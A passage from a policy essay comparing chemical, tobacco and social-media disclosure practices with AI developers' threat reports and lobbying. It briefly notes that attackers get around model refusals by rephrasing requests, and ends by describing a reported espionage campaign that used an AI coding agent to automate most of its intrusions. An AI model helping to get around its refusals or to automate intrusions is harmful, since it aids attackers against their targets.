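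The cap mattered most to companies with the most to disclose. A company with only animal studies would reach it at the 167th study and could submit the rest at no extra charge. In April, EPA (1991) gave companies with many records more time to review them and urged them to send in studies as they found them. The programme brought out many studies that companies had not reported, although they had been required to do so for well over a decade. Until then, EPA could not easily tell whether a company that reported nothing had found no risk or had decided not to report one.

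The audits did not reveal everything. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. EPA alleged that the company had learned in 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and had learned by 1991 that local water supplies contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed. EPA received the evidence in 2001 from a lawyer for local residents who were suing DuPont. In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million civil penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability.

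California's duty to report critical safety incidents resembles section 8(e) more than the Inventory. A particular event triggers the duty, and the developer is usually the first to decide whether that event has occurred. A regulator that receives no reports under such a duty has the same problem EPA had before 1991.

Even when companies reported, EPA often could not act on what it learned. To restrict a chemical, it had to present substantial evidence that the benefits outweighed the costs. According to GAO (1994), the auditing arm of Congress, EPA had regulated only four new and five existing chemicals that it found to present an unreasonable risk. EPA spent several years on a rule to phase out nearly all asbestos products, but in 1991 a federal appeals court decided that the evidence was insufficient. The Inventory put pressure on companies without requiring EPA to prove such a case, because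 investors and campaigners could act on the published figures.

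## Tobacco: disclosure that reassured without informing

The figures in the Toxics Release Inventory measured something close to what worried the public. American cigarette makers also published figures, along with pledges, an advertising code and a list of ingredients. Some of this material was false, but much of it was accurate and still gave smokers and officials the wrong idea.

Lawsuits are the main reason outsiders can compare these statements with what the companies knew. In 1999 the federal government sued the major manufacturers under RICO, an anti-racketeering law. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that they had defrauded smokers for decades. According to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, an appeals court upheld the main findings in 2009 and the Supreme Court declined to review the case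 in 2010. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief by the government's lawyers Katyal, West and colleagues, summarised the findings for the Supreme Court. The brief presents one side's case, but the companies had told the appeals court that they were not challenging any finding of fact.

### The Frank Statement and its research committee

By late 1953 at least five published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and cigarette sales and share prices were falling. Frightened customers were then a bigger threat to the companies than any particular law. But the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* had written in September that similar evidence against a food contaminant would have brought quick countermeasures.

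*United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*, a historian's expert testimony for the government, describes the industry's response. On December 14, 1953, the heads of every major company except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They had avoided such meetings since a price-fixing conviction in 1939. They wanted a committee to publicise their side of the case. John Hill, whose public relations firm they hired, thought that simply calling the harm unproven would look self-interested, and advised them to sponsor research.

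On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. They said that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were not injurious, and that they would fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

Parts of this were true. The companies did fund research, and they argued at trial that they had kept their pledges. Some scientists were also still undecided. Kessler found that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964, although Brandt dates the consensus to the 1950s.

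The companies withheld what their own scientists wrote. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a researcher at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published evidence and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman reported isolating cancer-causing compounds from the smoke of Camel cigarettes. By 1959 Reynolds had identified eight compounds that caused cancer in mice, including one that no outside researcher had yet reported. Katyal and colleagues write that the companies had already documented many carcinogens when the Frank Statement appeared in January 1954. Rodgman's papers came later, so they are weaker evidence that Reynolds knew all this at the time than that it stood by the statement after learning more.

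The research committee was less independent than smokers would have supposed. Its first chairman was the retired president of Brown & Williamson, its executive director came from Hill's firm and had no scientific training, and a group of industry lawyers oversaw its work. A reader who checked would have found that the committee funded real science, but according to Brandt it was mostly basic research on how cancers develop, which had little bearing on whether cigarettes caused them.

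The companies also agreed not to compete by implying that their own cigarettes were less risky than others. This prevented unravelling, because smokers could learn nothing from one company's silence about risk when all the companies had agreed to stay silent.

In a 1972 internal memorandum, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described nearly twenty years of this strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch quotes the memorandum from the court's opinion.

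### The 1964 advertising code

In January 1964 the Surgeon General's committee concluded that smoking was a health hazard, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, moved to require warnings on packs and in advertisements. Nine manufacturers responded with a voluntary advertising code. Larry Pontius's *Decision and Aftermath* traces the code's origins to the cancer scare of 1953. The code banned advertising aimed at people under 21 and positive claims about health. Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, administered it and could fine violators up to $100,000.

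This looked stricter than Responsible Care, which never expelled a member. But according to EBSCO's account, the limits were hard to interpret and enforce. For example, an advertisement can appeal to 16-year-olds even if no one can show that it was aimed at them.

The FTC issued its rule in June 1964, then delayed it at a House committee's request so that Congress could study the matter. In 1965 Congress required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The same law barred the FTC, states and cities from requiring any other warning on packs, or any warning at all in advertisements, until at least 1969, as the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy recounts. This differs from the preemption model, in which voluntary action prevents a law, because the cigarette companies got a weak law that prevented stronger ones.

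It is uncertain how much the code contributed to this outcome, because the companies also lobbied hard. The restriction did not last. In February 1969, with the law about to expire, the Federal Communications Commission said it would propose banning cigarette advertisements from radio and television, and Congress enacted such a ban the next year.

Later evidence casts doubt on the code's promise about young people. Kessler found that the companies had avidly sought young people as "replacement smokers" while the Tobacco Institute denied that the companies marketed to them. That finding covers half a century and does not establish how often companies broke the code in the 1960s. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, which showed that the industry knew voluntary agreements did not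 work. Companies promoted them anyway, to keep out mandatory rules and gain access to governments. The document is some evidence about the American code, but it comes from another country and was written 25 years later.

### An accurate number that misled smokers

Tar is the sticky residue of tobacco smoke and carries many of its carcinogens. In 1960 the manufacturers agreed with the FTC to stop advertising tar and nicotine levels. In 1966 the FTC allowed them to state the levels again if a standard machine test supported the figures. Companies could not add any claim about reduced health risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trade Commission Guidance Regarding Tar and Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes*. The FTC then set up a laboratory to run the test, and in 1970 it proposed a rule requiring companies to print the results in their advertisements. The major manufacturers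 agreed to do so voluntarily, and the FTC suspended the rule.

Officials had good reason to want these numbers, because the US Public Health Service had concluded in 1966 that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would probably do less harm. If so, smokers who could not quit would benefit from knowing which brands had less.

In the test, a machine drew a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute, and a filter caught the residue for weighing. Any competent laboratory could repeat the procedure, so a company could not easily fake its result. This made the published figure a verifiable disclosure, in the terms used for misuse reports.

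But people, unlike the machine, smoke to get nicotine, and if a cigarette gives them less of it per puff, they take bigger or more frequent puffs. This is called compensation. Manufacturers also put tiny holes in the paper around the filter. On the machine, these let in air that diluted the smoke and lowered the reading, but a smoker could draw harder or cover the holes with lips or fingers.

Suppose a cigarette's undiluted smoke contains 0.04 milligrams of tar per millilitre, and the machine takes ten puffs. The manufacturer then adds enough holes for air to make up half of each puff.

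| Cigarette and how it is smoked | Volume drawn | Tar per millilitre | Total tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No holes, on the machine | 350 ml | 0.04 mg | 14 mg |
| Holes, on the machine | 350 ml | 0.02 mg | 7 mg |
| Holes, smoker takes 14 puffs of 50 ml | 700 ml | 0.02 mg | 14 mg |
| Holes covered, ten puffs of 35 ml | 350 ml | 0.04 mg | 14 mg |

The advertised figure of 7 milligrams would be correct, but a smoker who switched brands to halve their tar would inhale as much as before. Real smokers came close to this. *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* reports that people who switched to low-yield brands did not substantially change their exposure.

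Neither more careful measurement nor more disclosure would have helped, because the machine measured the wrong thing. Brands with low readings had good reason to advertise them, so unravelling could have continued until smokers knew every brand's machine yield. They still would not have known how much tar they inhaled, or even which brand would give them less. Companies also had an incentive to make the wrong kind of improvement, since they could lower the figure by adding holes.

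The FTC acknowledged this limitation from the start. According to the National Cancer Institute, the FTC wrote in 1967 that the test was not meant to determine how much tar and nicotine "any human smoker" inhaled. Millions of people saw the number in advertisements but never read that caveat.

The companies knew more than the FTC did. Kessler found that they had known for decades that filtered and low-tar cigarettes did not meaningfully reduce the risk, but promoted them as less harmful to keep smokers from quitting. By 2005 these brands made up more than four-fifths of American cigarette sales.

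In December 2008 the FTC (2008) withdrew its guidance, 42 years after issuing it. The agency had explained in a press release that July that the figures gave no meaningful information about how much tar and nicotine smokers received, or about how brands compared. In a concurring statement, Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour welcomed the removal of the agency's "apparent imprimatur" from cigarette advertisements. The companies had by then argued in court that the FTC had approved labels such as "light". The judges rejected the argument, but an agency that endorses a bad measure makes that measure harder to attack.

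### The 1994 list of additives

In February 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that it might regulate cigarettes as drugs if manufacturers used nicotine to satisfy addiction. Its commissioner, David Kessler (2004), supervised its investigation of the industry and later testified about it in the racketeering case. In April, as the companies' chief executives prepared to face a House subcommittee, six manufacturers published a combined list of 599 ingredients they added to tobacco. They had been giving the government such a list in confidence under a 1984 law.

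The list was real, and many of the ingredients were familiar from food, but it omitted the amounts and which brands contained each additive. It also left out most of what makes cigarettes dangerous, because the worst substances form when the tobacco itself burns. Rodgman had found carcinogens in the smoke of Camels in the 1950s, and no list of additives would have included them.

The 1994 list also did not explain what the additives were for. It included ammonia compounds, which released more of the nicotine in tobacco, according to an internal Brown & Williamson handbook that the FDA told Congress about in June 1994. In 2006 the court found that the companies had manipulated nicotine to create and sustain addiction, which readers could not have learned from a list of additive names.

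The list did not end the dispute. The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had none. In 2009, Congress gave the FDA that authority and required manufacturers to report their ingredients by brand and quantity.

### California's lesson for AI

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics how the state should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published the following June, uses tobacco as one of its main historical cases. It argues that tobacco companies drowned out independent research while Congress was deciding what to do, and that weak federal law then blocked stronger action by the states. South Dakota, for example, had considered requiring a skull and crossbones on cigarette packs.

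They draw three lessons. First, AI developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their models, so policymakers and outside experts need access to the developers' internal research. Second, someone independent must also check companies' claims, because companies can distort public understanding even when evidence is available. Third, secrecy leads to lawsuits. In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

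Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers, many of which have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. They also note that people can avoid much of the risk of smoking by not smoking, whereas nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. They claim, plausibly, that a stronger warning in 1965 would have changed smoking behaviour more, but they don't estimate how much more.

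### Harm to customers and harm by customers

Cigarettes harm people who use them as the manufacturer intends. Honestly disclosing that harm would have threatened all of the companies' sales, so they had a very strong reason to hide it. A misuse report describes harm that a few customers did to other people, and it presents the developer as having stopped them. Developers voluntarily report cases in which their models helped criminals, whereas a cigarette company in 1954 would have hidden the equivalent. The tobacco record therefore gives no reason to presume that developers generally hide misuse.

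The tobacco comparison is more relevant to harms whose disclosure could threaten the developer's own product, such as some people becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot through ordinary use, or internal tests finding a dangerous flaw in a model about to go on sale. Threat-intelligence reports do not cover such harms. A legislator who reads a great deal about hackers and propagandists may come to think of AI risk as a problem of bad users, much as a newspaper reader in the 1950s could learn from the tobacco committee that cancer had many possible causes. There is no evidence that AI developers choose their subject to create this impression, but the reports could create it whatever the motive.

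The lesson about manufactured doubt applies poorly to AI developers. Cigarette makers gained when the public thought the danger was uncertain. An AI developer may instead gain from alarm, as Altman suggested when he alleged fear-based marketing. An official who learned from tobacco only to distrust reassurance could fail to notice that a warning is exaggerated.

AI regulators are worse off than tobacco regulators were in one respect. Outside scientists established the danger of smoking without the companies' help. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed some 40,000 British doctors, and an American Cancer Society study followed more than 200,000 men. Researchers in both studies could ask participants whether they smoked, but victims of AI misuse can rarely tell researchers whether AI was involved. California's argument for independent checks is therefore stronger for AI misuse than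 for tobacco.

Disclosure can reassure without informing even when nobody intends to mislead. A public agency adopted the tar test and at first believed in its value. Similarly, a developer could accurately report that its model refuses 99 percent of a fixed set of openly malicious requests, while attackers get around the refusals by changing how they ask, as smokers compensated by changing how they smoked.

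Internal records matter as much for AI as they did for tobacco. Hill's papers on his tobacco clients became available to researchers only in 1992, and the racketeering trial began 50 years after the Frank Statement. The court also fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven of its executives and officers had violated an order to preserve documents. An investigator can compare a threat report with the cases it omits only if the developer has kept a record of them.

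## Online platforms: takedown reports and the laws that followed

Social media companies' takedown reports are the closest precedent for AI developers' threat-intelligence reports. From 2018, Facebook and Twitter regularly published accounts of covert influence operations they had found and removed. Some of the people who did this work later moved to AI developers. Ben Nimmo, for example, devised the Breakout Scale in 2020, became Meta's global threat intelligence lead and joined OpenAI in 2024. Germany and the European Union have also required platforms to report their moderation work, so the platforms' record includes evidence on both voluntary and mandatory reporting.

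### Facebook and the 2016 election

Two days after the November 2016 US presidential election, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on the site had influenced the result (Abramson, 2017). Ten months later, Facebook disclosed that Russians had probably bought political advertisements (Abramson, 2017).

In between, Facebook's security staff had published a white paper on information operations. They blamed "malicious actors" and named no country, but wrote that Facebook's data did not contradict the US intelligence agencies, which had blamed Russia. *Facebook Reportedly Cut Russia References From April Election Report* (Huddleston, 2017) relays a *Wall Street Journal* story, based on anonymous sources, that the company cut several pages after its lawyers and policy team advised against mentioning Russia, reportedly because Facebook was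 still mostly speculating about Russia's role. That was a legitimate reason to leave Russia out, but it was also convenient for the company, and readers of the paper could not have known whether caution or convenience mattered more.

As late as June 2017, Facebook said it had found no Russian purchases of election advertising, according to Fortune's *Facebook Says Russia-Based Operation Likely Spent Big on Divisive Ads* (2017). On September 6, its chief security officer announced that about 470 fake accounts and Pages, probably run from Russia, had spent roughly $100,000 on 3,000 advertisements (Stamos, 2017). Two weeks later, Facebook agreed to give the advertisements to Congress. In October, its head of policy estimated that 10 million people in the United States had seen them (Schrage, *Hard Questions*, 2017).

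The advertisements were the smaller part of the operation. By the time of a Senate hearing on November 1, Facebook had told Congress that 120 Russian-backed Pages had also published 80,000 unpaid posts, reaching an estimated 126 million people. Senator Mark Warner's office (2017) gave the Senate Intelligence Committee some of the credit for making the companies' findings public. Warner was the committee's vice-chairman and had an interest in saying so, but the order of events is consistent with his office's claim.

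These figures don't contradict each other. The September announcement was accurate but covered only advertisements, so a reader would have badly underestimated the operation. The figure of 126 million could lead readers to overestimate it, because it included everyone who might have received even one of the posts over two years. Facebook told Congress that the posts made up about one in 23,000 items in users' feeds. Neither number measures whether the posts changed anyone's vote.

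In October 2017 three senators introduced the Honest Ads Act, which would have made large platforms keep a public file of political advertisements and their buyers. Facebook announced its own archive of political advertisements, Zuckerberg endorsed the bill in April 2018, and the archive opened in the United States that May. Congress never passed the bill, as the preemption model predicts, although the bill also had little Republican support and might have failed anyway.

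### What outsiders could check

Facebook's takedown reports covered "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for accounts working together to mislead people about who they are. The reports usually gave the number of accounts removed, their followers and advertising spending, the country they came from and some sample posts. From March 2020 Facebook collected these cases into monthly reports, and later quarterly ones.

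Facebook often gave outside researchers at Graphika, the Atlantic Council and the Stanford Internet Observatory a list of accounts it was about to remove, and the researchers published their own analyses. Twitter went further in October 2018, when it released more than 10 million tweets from accounts it had linked to Russia and Iran for anyone to study. An AI developer would find this harder to imitate because prompts, unlike tweets, are not already public.

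Outsiders could use this material to check how the accounts had behaved, but not to check attributions based on login records. They also could not see networks that a company had found but not reported, or had never looked for. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), which proposes similar reporting for AI developers, warns that social media companies rarely give outsiders enough access to validate their disclosures.

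Much of what is known about the omissions comes from former employees. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook dismissed in 2020, had found that staff of the Honduran president's Page were running hundreds of fake Pages to make him look popular. Facebook took almost a year to remove them, and did not mention the delay when it published the case. Zhang said that the company acted faster when it risked bad publicity in the United States or other rich countries. Facebook disputed her account and pointed to the more than 100 networks it had removed. Both could be right, since Facebook could have removed that many networks while acting on some more slowly than others.

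In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress and the securities regulator internal documents. In one of them, Facebook's researchers estimated that it acted on only 3 to 5 percent of hate speech. The company was publicly reporting that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found well over 90 percent before any user complained. If users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40, 38 of which its own systems found, it can truthfully report a rate of 95 percent while missing 960 posts. Facebook answered that the best measure was how often users saw hate speech, which it put at about 5 in every 10,000 views. That figure is usefully measured against all views, but it depends on how well the company recognises hate speech in its samples.

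Facebook also withheld a report it had already written. In August 2021 it published a list of the most widely viewed posts in the second quarter, which looked harmless. The *New York Times* then revealed that executives had shelved the first-quarter edition because they feared its most-viewed link would look bad. The link was to a news story about a doctor who had died after a Covid vaccination. Facebook released the report the next day. Readers had not treated the missing edition as bad news, because they had not known it existed.

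### Codes that companies adopted together

In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Its members share a database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. When one company adds a fingerprint, the others can find copies on their own services, and each decides whether to remove them. After a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, members added fingerprints of more than 800 distinct versions of the video.

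The forum addresses a problem that no single company could solve, since a video removed from one site quickly turns up on another. But outsiders cannot inspect the database, so they cannot tell how much lawful material, such as news footage, members remove because of it. The forum also did not prevent legislation. In 2021 the EU adopted a regulation that requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

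The EU approached disinformation differently, through a voluntary Code of Practice. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed it in 2018, after the European Commission had pressed the industry to write it. The companies largely chose what to measure, and their reports seldom gave comparable figures for each country. A much longer code followed in 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left it in May 2023.

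In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the text as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, with effect from July. Joining is still voluntary, but the largest platforms that join must have their compliance audited every year, and regulators can consider the code when they judge whether a platform has reduced its risks. As the code gained legal force, companies became less willing to sign all of its commitments. Shortly before the change, Google told the Commission that it would not adopt those on fact-checking.

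*Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021) compares platforms with older industries, including films, video games, broadcast advertising and airline reservation systems. It concludes, from a small sample, that self-regulation works best when there is a credible threat of government regulation, and that companies with similar businesses may follow common rules when this benefits them all. American video game makers, for example, began rating their games in 1994 under threat of legislation, and big retailers then declined to stock unrated ones.

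By this standard, GIFCT had better prospects than the disinformation code. Hardly any advertiser wants to appear beside a terrorist video, but companies disagree about what counts as disinformation and may earn money from it. Nobody outside a platform can see which networks it missed, so neither arrangement had an equivalent of the retailers, who could easily see whether a game carried a rating.

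A companion article, *Social Media Companies Should Self-Regulate. Now* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021), urged platforms to form a coalition because effective self-regulation can "keep government regulators at bay". The two pieces of advice conflict, because a coalition that removes the threat of regulation also removes one of the main reasons for its members to keep their promises.

### Germany counts complaints

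Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, came fully into force in January 2018, after the government had tried and failed to get platforms to regulate themselves. It required large social networks to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to publish a report every six months. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, compared the first reports:

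| Platform | Complaints, January–June 2018 | Complaints, July–December 2018 | Staff for these complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 256,462 | More than 50 |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 250,957 | About 100 |
| Facebook | 886 | 500 | About 65 |

Facebook had the most users and by far the fewest complaints. In the first half of the year, its dedicated team received about 14 complaints per member, compared with around 5,000 per member at Twitter.

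Heldt traced most of the difference to the design of the complaint forms. On Twitter and YouTube, a user who reported a post could tick a box to complain under the new law. On Facebook, the button beside a post let users report only violations of Facebook's own rules. The form for complaints under the law was behind a separate link, next to the company's registration details, and included a warning that a false statement might be punishable.

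All three companies also checked a post against their own rules first, and considered German law only if the post passed. A company could therefore remove a post that broke both without recording it as illegal. It could make the official count almost as low as it liked without falsifying anything. *Regulating transparency?* (Wagner, Rozgonyi et al., 2020) compared Facebook's design with Twitter's and connected such choices to "dark patterns", interfaces that manipulate users.

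In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million. According to Drabiniok (2019), *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, the regulator accused the company of reporting only a fraction of the complaints about unlawful content, leaving out many that users had made through the ordinary reporting button. The regulator reached that conclusion partly by comparing the legally required report with a separate report Facebook published on enforcing its own rules. It also found that Facebook had not adequately explained how it handled complaints and informed complainants.

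Facebook replied that the law was unclear, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019). This was a fair objection, because the law called for an "easily recognisable" complaint procedure but did not require companies to build it into their existing tools. The fine was small, at less than half an hour of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

Facebook continued to report far fewer complaints than Twitter and YouTube. The Star's *Germany insists self-regulation not enough for Facebook* (2020) reports that Facebook removed 1,392 posts under the law in 2019, about a third of the complaints it received. Twitter and YouTube were still reporting more than a quarter of a million complaints. The German government (2020) proposed amendments to make the reports more informative and easier to compare, but the DSA largely replaced the law in 2024.

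### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The DSA goes much further than the German law. Besides publishing periodic reports, platforms must send an entry to a public Transparency Database whenever they remove a post, suspend an account or impose a similar restriction. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) lists what each entry must contain, including the facts behind the decision, the law or company rule the user broke, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. Outsiders can add up the entries and compare the totals with the company's own report.

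The database opened in September 2023. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined all 353 million entries that eight social media platforms made in the first 100 days. They found that a significant fraction of the entries were inconsistent, either internally or with the companies' reports.

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compares Instagram's reports with the database over several rounds of reporting. Instagram's third report listed 18.0 million account terminations, but the database contained only 12.6 million for the same period. The fourth report listed 18.5 million, while the database contained 23.7 million. Consistent under-recording in either source could not explain both mismatches. Instagram's reported content removals also fell, without explanation, from 76 million in the first report to under 7 million in the fourth,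 so a regulator could not tell whether users were behaving better, Instagram was enforcing its rules less, or it had changed how it counted.

The Commission tried to fix some of these problems with standard templates, which platforms had to use for data from July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, tested the first results, using 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025. They compared how often each platform had enforced its own rules without a complaint. The two sources should give the same number:

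| Platform | Actions in the company's report | Actions in the public database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

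Snapchat made the opposite error for actions that followed a complaint about illegal content. Its report listed 2,961 of them, while the database had nearly 1.8 million.

X's database entries were the least plausible. It submitted almost nothing for the first eight weeks, and its median delay over the half-year was 31 days. Nearly all of its about 218,000 entries concerned synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. X said it had handled almost every one without automation on the day a user created the content. Its periodic report was much more detailed and consistent, which suggests that different teams prepared the two.

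The templates also ask for recall, which AI developers' threat reports lack. Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that an automated system catches. Facebook reported a recall of 52 percent and an accuracy of 100 percent. Both figures can be correct because most posts are harmless. If 100 posts in a million break the rules, and the system catches 52 of them and wrongly flags two harmless posts, it makes 50 mistakes in a million decisions and is 99.995 percent accurate. If a company published only that accuracy figure, readers couldn't tell that its system had missed almost half of the rule-breaking posts.

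YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 percent for users' content and 99.96 percent for advertisements. It is more likely that YouTube measured the two differently than that its systems missed nearly every violation by ordinary users. Readers cannot correct for the difference without knowing how YouTube measured each.

Requiring companies to publish counts therefore produces comparable figures only if the law fixes the categories and someone checks that companies use them. Germany left companies too much freedom in how they counted. The EU specified far more, and the figures for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest now roughly agree, but companies still submitted files that broke the instructions. Trujillo and colleagues recommend automatic checks before publication and clearer definitions of terms such as "automated", which platforms evidently interpret differently.

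The 2026 audit covers only eight platforms in their first six months under the new templates, and some mistakes may disappear with practice. When two figures conflict, the audit cannot show which is right or why they differ, and it would miss any action that a company left out of both. Even a perfect match would show only that a platform had counted its own decisions consistently, not how much harmful content it had failed to find. AI misuse would be even harder to count, because a misuse case is a less definite unit than a deleted post.

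### When companies withdrew access

Platforms could easily reverse their voluntary openness. Twitter stopped releasing archives of influence operations after Musk bought it in October 2022, and in 2023 it ended the free data access that many academic studies had depended on. In August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered a replacement with some richer data, but most news organisations could not use it.

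By then, some of the political pressure in the United States had changed direction, as Republican legislators accused platforms and researchers of censoring conservatives. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had checked many of Facebook's takedowns, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional inquiries. Cost and new ownership also played a part, so the cutbacks do not clearly show that companies disclose only under threat of regulation.

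In Europe, the DSA obliges the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to some of the same data. In December 2025, more than two years after this duty began to apply to X, the Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

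## What developers asked of governments while publishing

AI developers have told governments in writing what they want from the law, so outsiders can compare those requests with the threat reports the companies were publishing at the time. A developer may publish to help defenders, to sell its product, to forestall a law, or to invite a law that burdens its rivals more than itself. It can have several of these motives at once, but each leads to different expectations:

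| Explanation | Timing | Content | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping defenders | Soon after the discovery | Details that let others recognise the attacker | Requests for better information sharing, if any |
| Marketing | Near a product launch | Signs of a capable model and a vigilant company | No particular position |
| Forestalling law | While a bill is pending | Signs that the company has misuse under control | Opposition to binding rules, citing the reports |
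| Inviting law that burdens rivals | While officials are drafting rules | Dangers that rivals cause or handle badly | Support for rules the company already meets |

Timing is the weakest of these tests. If a company publishes every 91 days, about as often as Google does, roughly a third of policy events would fall within two weeks of a report by chance, because that window covers 29 of every 91 days. If it publishes monthly, nearly every event would fall that close to a report. On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It published its Burke Institute report four days later, but that report was about a Russian influence operation, which had no evident connection with the request.

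### OpenAI's case against state rules

In August 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety testing of some models before release. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. The company argued that the federal government should handle risks such as biological and nuclear weapons, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It also cited the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers had made to the White House in 2023. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

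OpenAI's letter about SB 1047 cited voluntary commitments, as a company trying to forestall a law would. It did not mention the report on an Iranian influence operation that OpenAI had published five days earlier. This omission is modest evidence against the idea that OpenAI published threat reports to stop the bill. The evidence would be stronger if SB 1047 had dealt with propaganda rather than catastrophic harm.

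In 2025 OpenAI linked its threat-intelligence reports to its lobbying. It opened the February report by citing its Economic Blueprint and the June report by citing its submission to the White House on a national AI plan. In both introductions OpenAI called for rules against "actual harms", but it did not mention that it had also asked for relief from state law in the two policy papers.

OpenAI's blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), proposed that developers voluntarily work with federal agencies to test models and exchange information. In return, states could not regulate those companies on the types of risk those agencies handled. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, repeated the offer in the March submission, counting 781 AI-related state bills that year and naming SB 1047, by then vetoed, as an example of the rules participating companies should be protected from. Those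 companies would also receive classified threat intelligence and an easier route to government contracts.

OpenAI wanted stricter rules for its Chinese competitors. Lehane proposed barring China from American AI systems, and suggested that data centres in trusted countries avoid Chinese equipment and any Chinese models that created security risks. The submission also warned that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud. The threat reports made a small change to the blueprint's wording that fits this emphasis. The blueprint had called for preventing "government use of AI tools" to control citizens or coerce other states, but both reports referred to "authoritarian regimes" instead of governments.

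OpenAI's lobbying for less law at home and more law against foreign rivals therefore fits both legal explanations. It explains less well why the reports exist, because OpenAI began the series 11 months before it published the blueprint, and organisations with no misuse to report wanted similar policies. Just Security lists the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those that made submissions in March 2025. It found that the submissions converged on several themes, including export controls and federal limits on state AI laws. OpenAI's policy aims probably influenced how it introduced its reports more than whether it published them.

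In August 2025, with SB 53 before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI had committed to working with such an agency and had signed the code. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, suspected that the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". The proposal would have weakened a separate California law. But the EU code demanded more than a promise to publish threat reports, because its signatories must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. A developer could also have qualified through a federal agreement alone, which carried no such deadlines.

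### The November 2025 espionage case

Anthropic's best-known threat report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attracted more suspicion than any of OpenAI's. The company published it on November 13, 2025, after its investigators concluded that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to automate 80 to 90 percent of an espionage operation against about 30 organisations. According to SecureWorld (2025), the targets included technology, finance and chemical companies as well as government bodies, and Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". A handful of the intrusions succeeded. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that the country does not support hacking.

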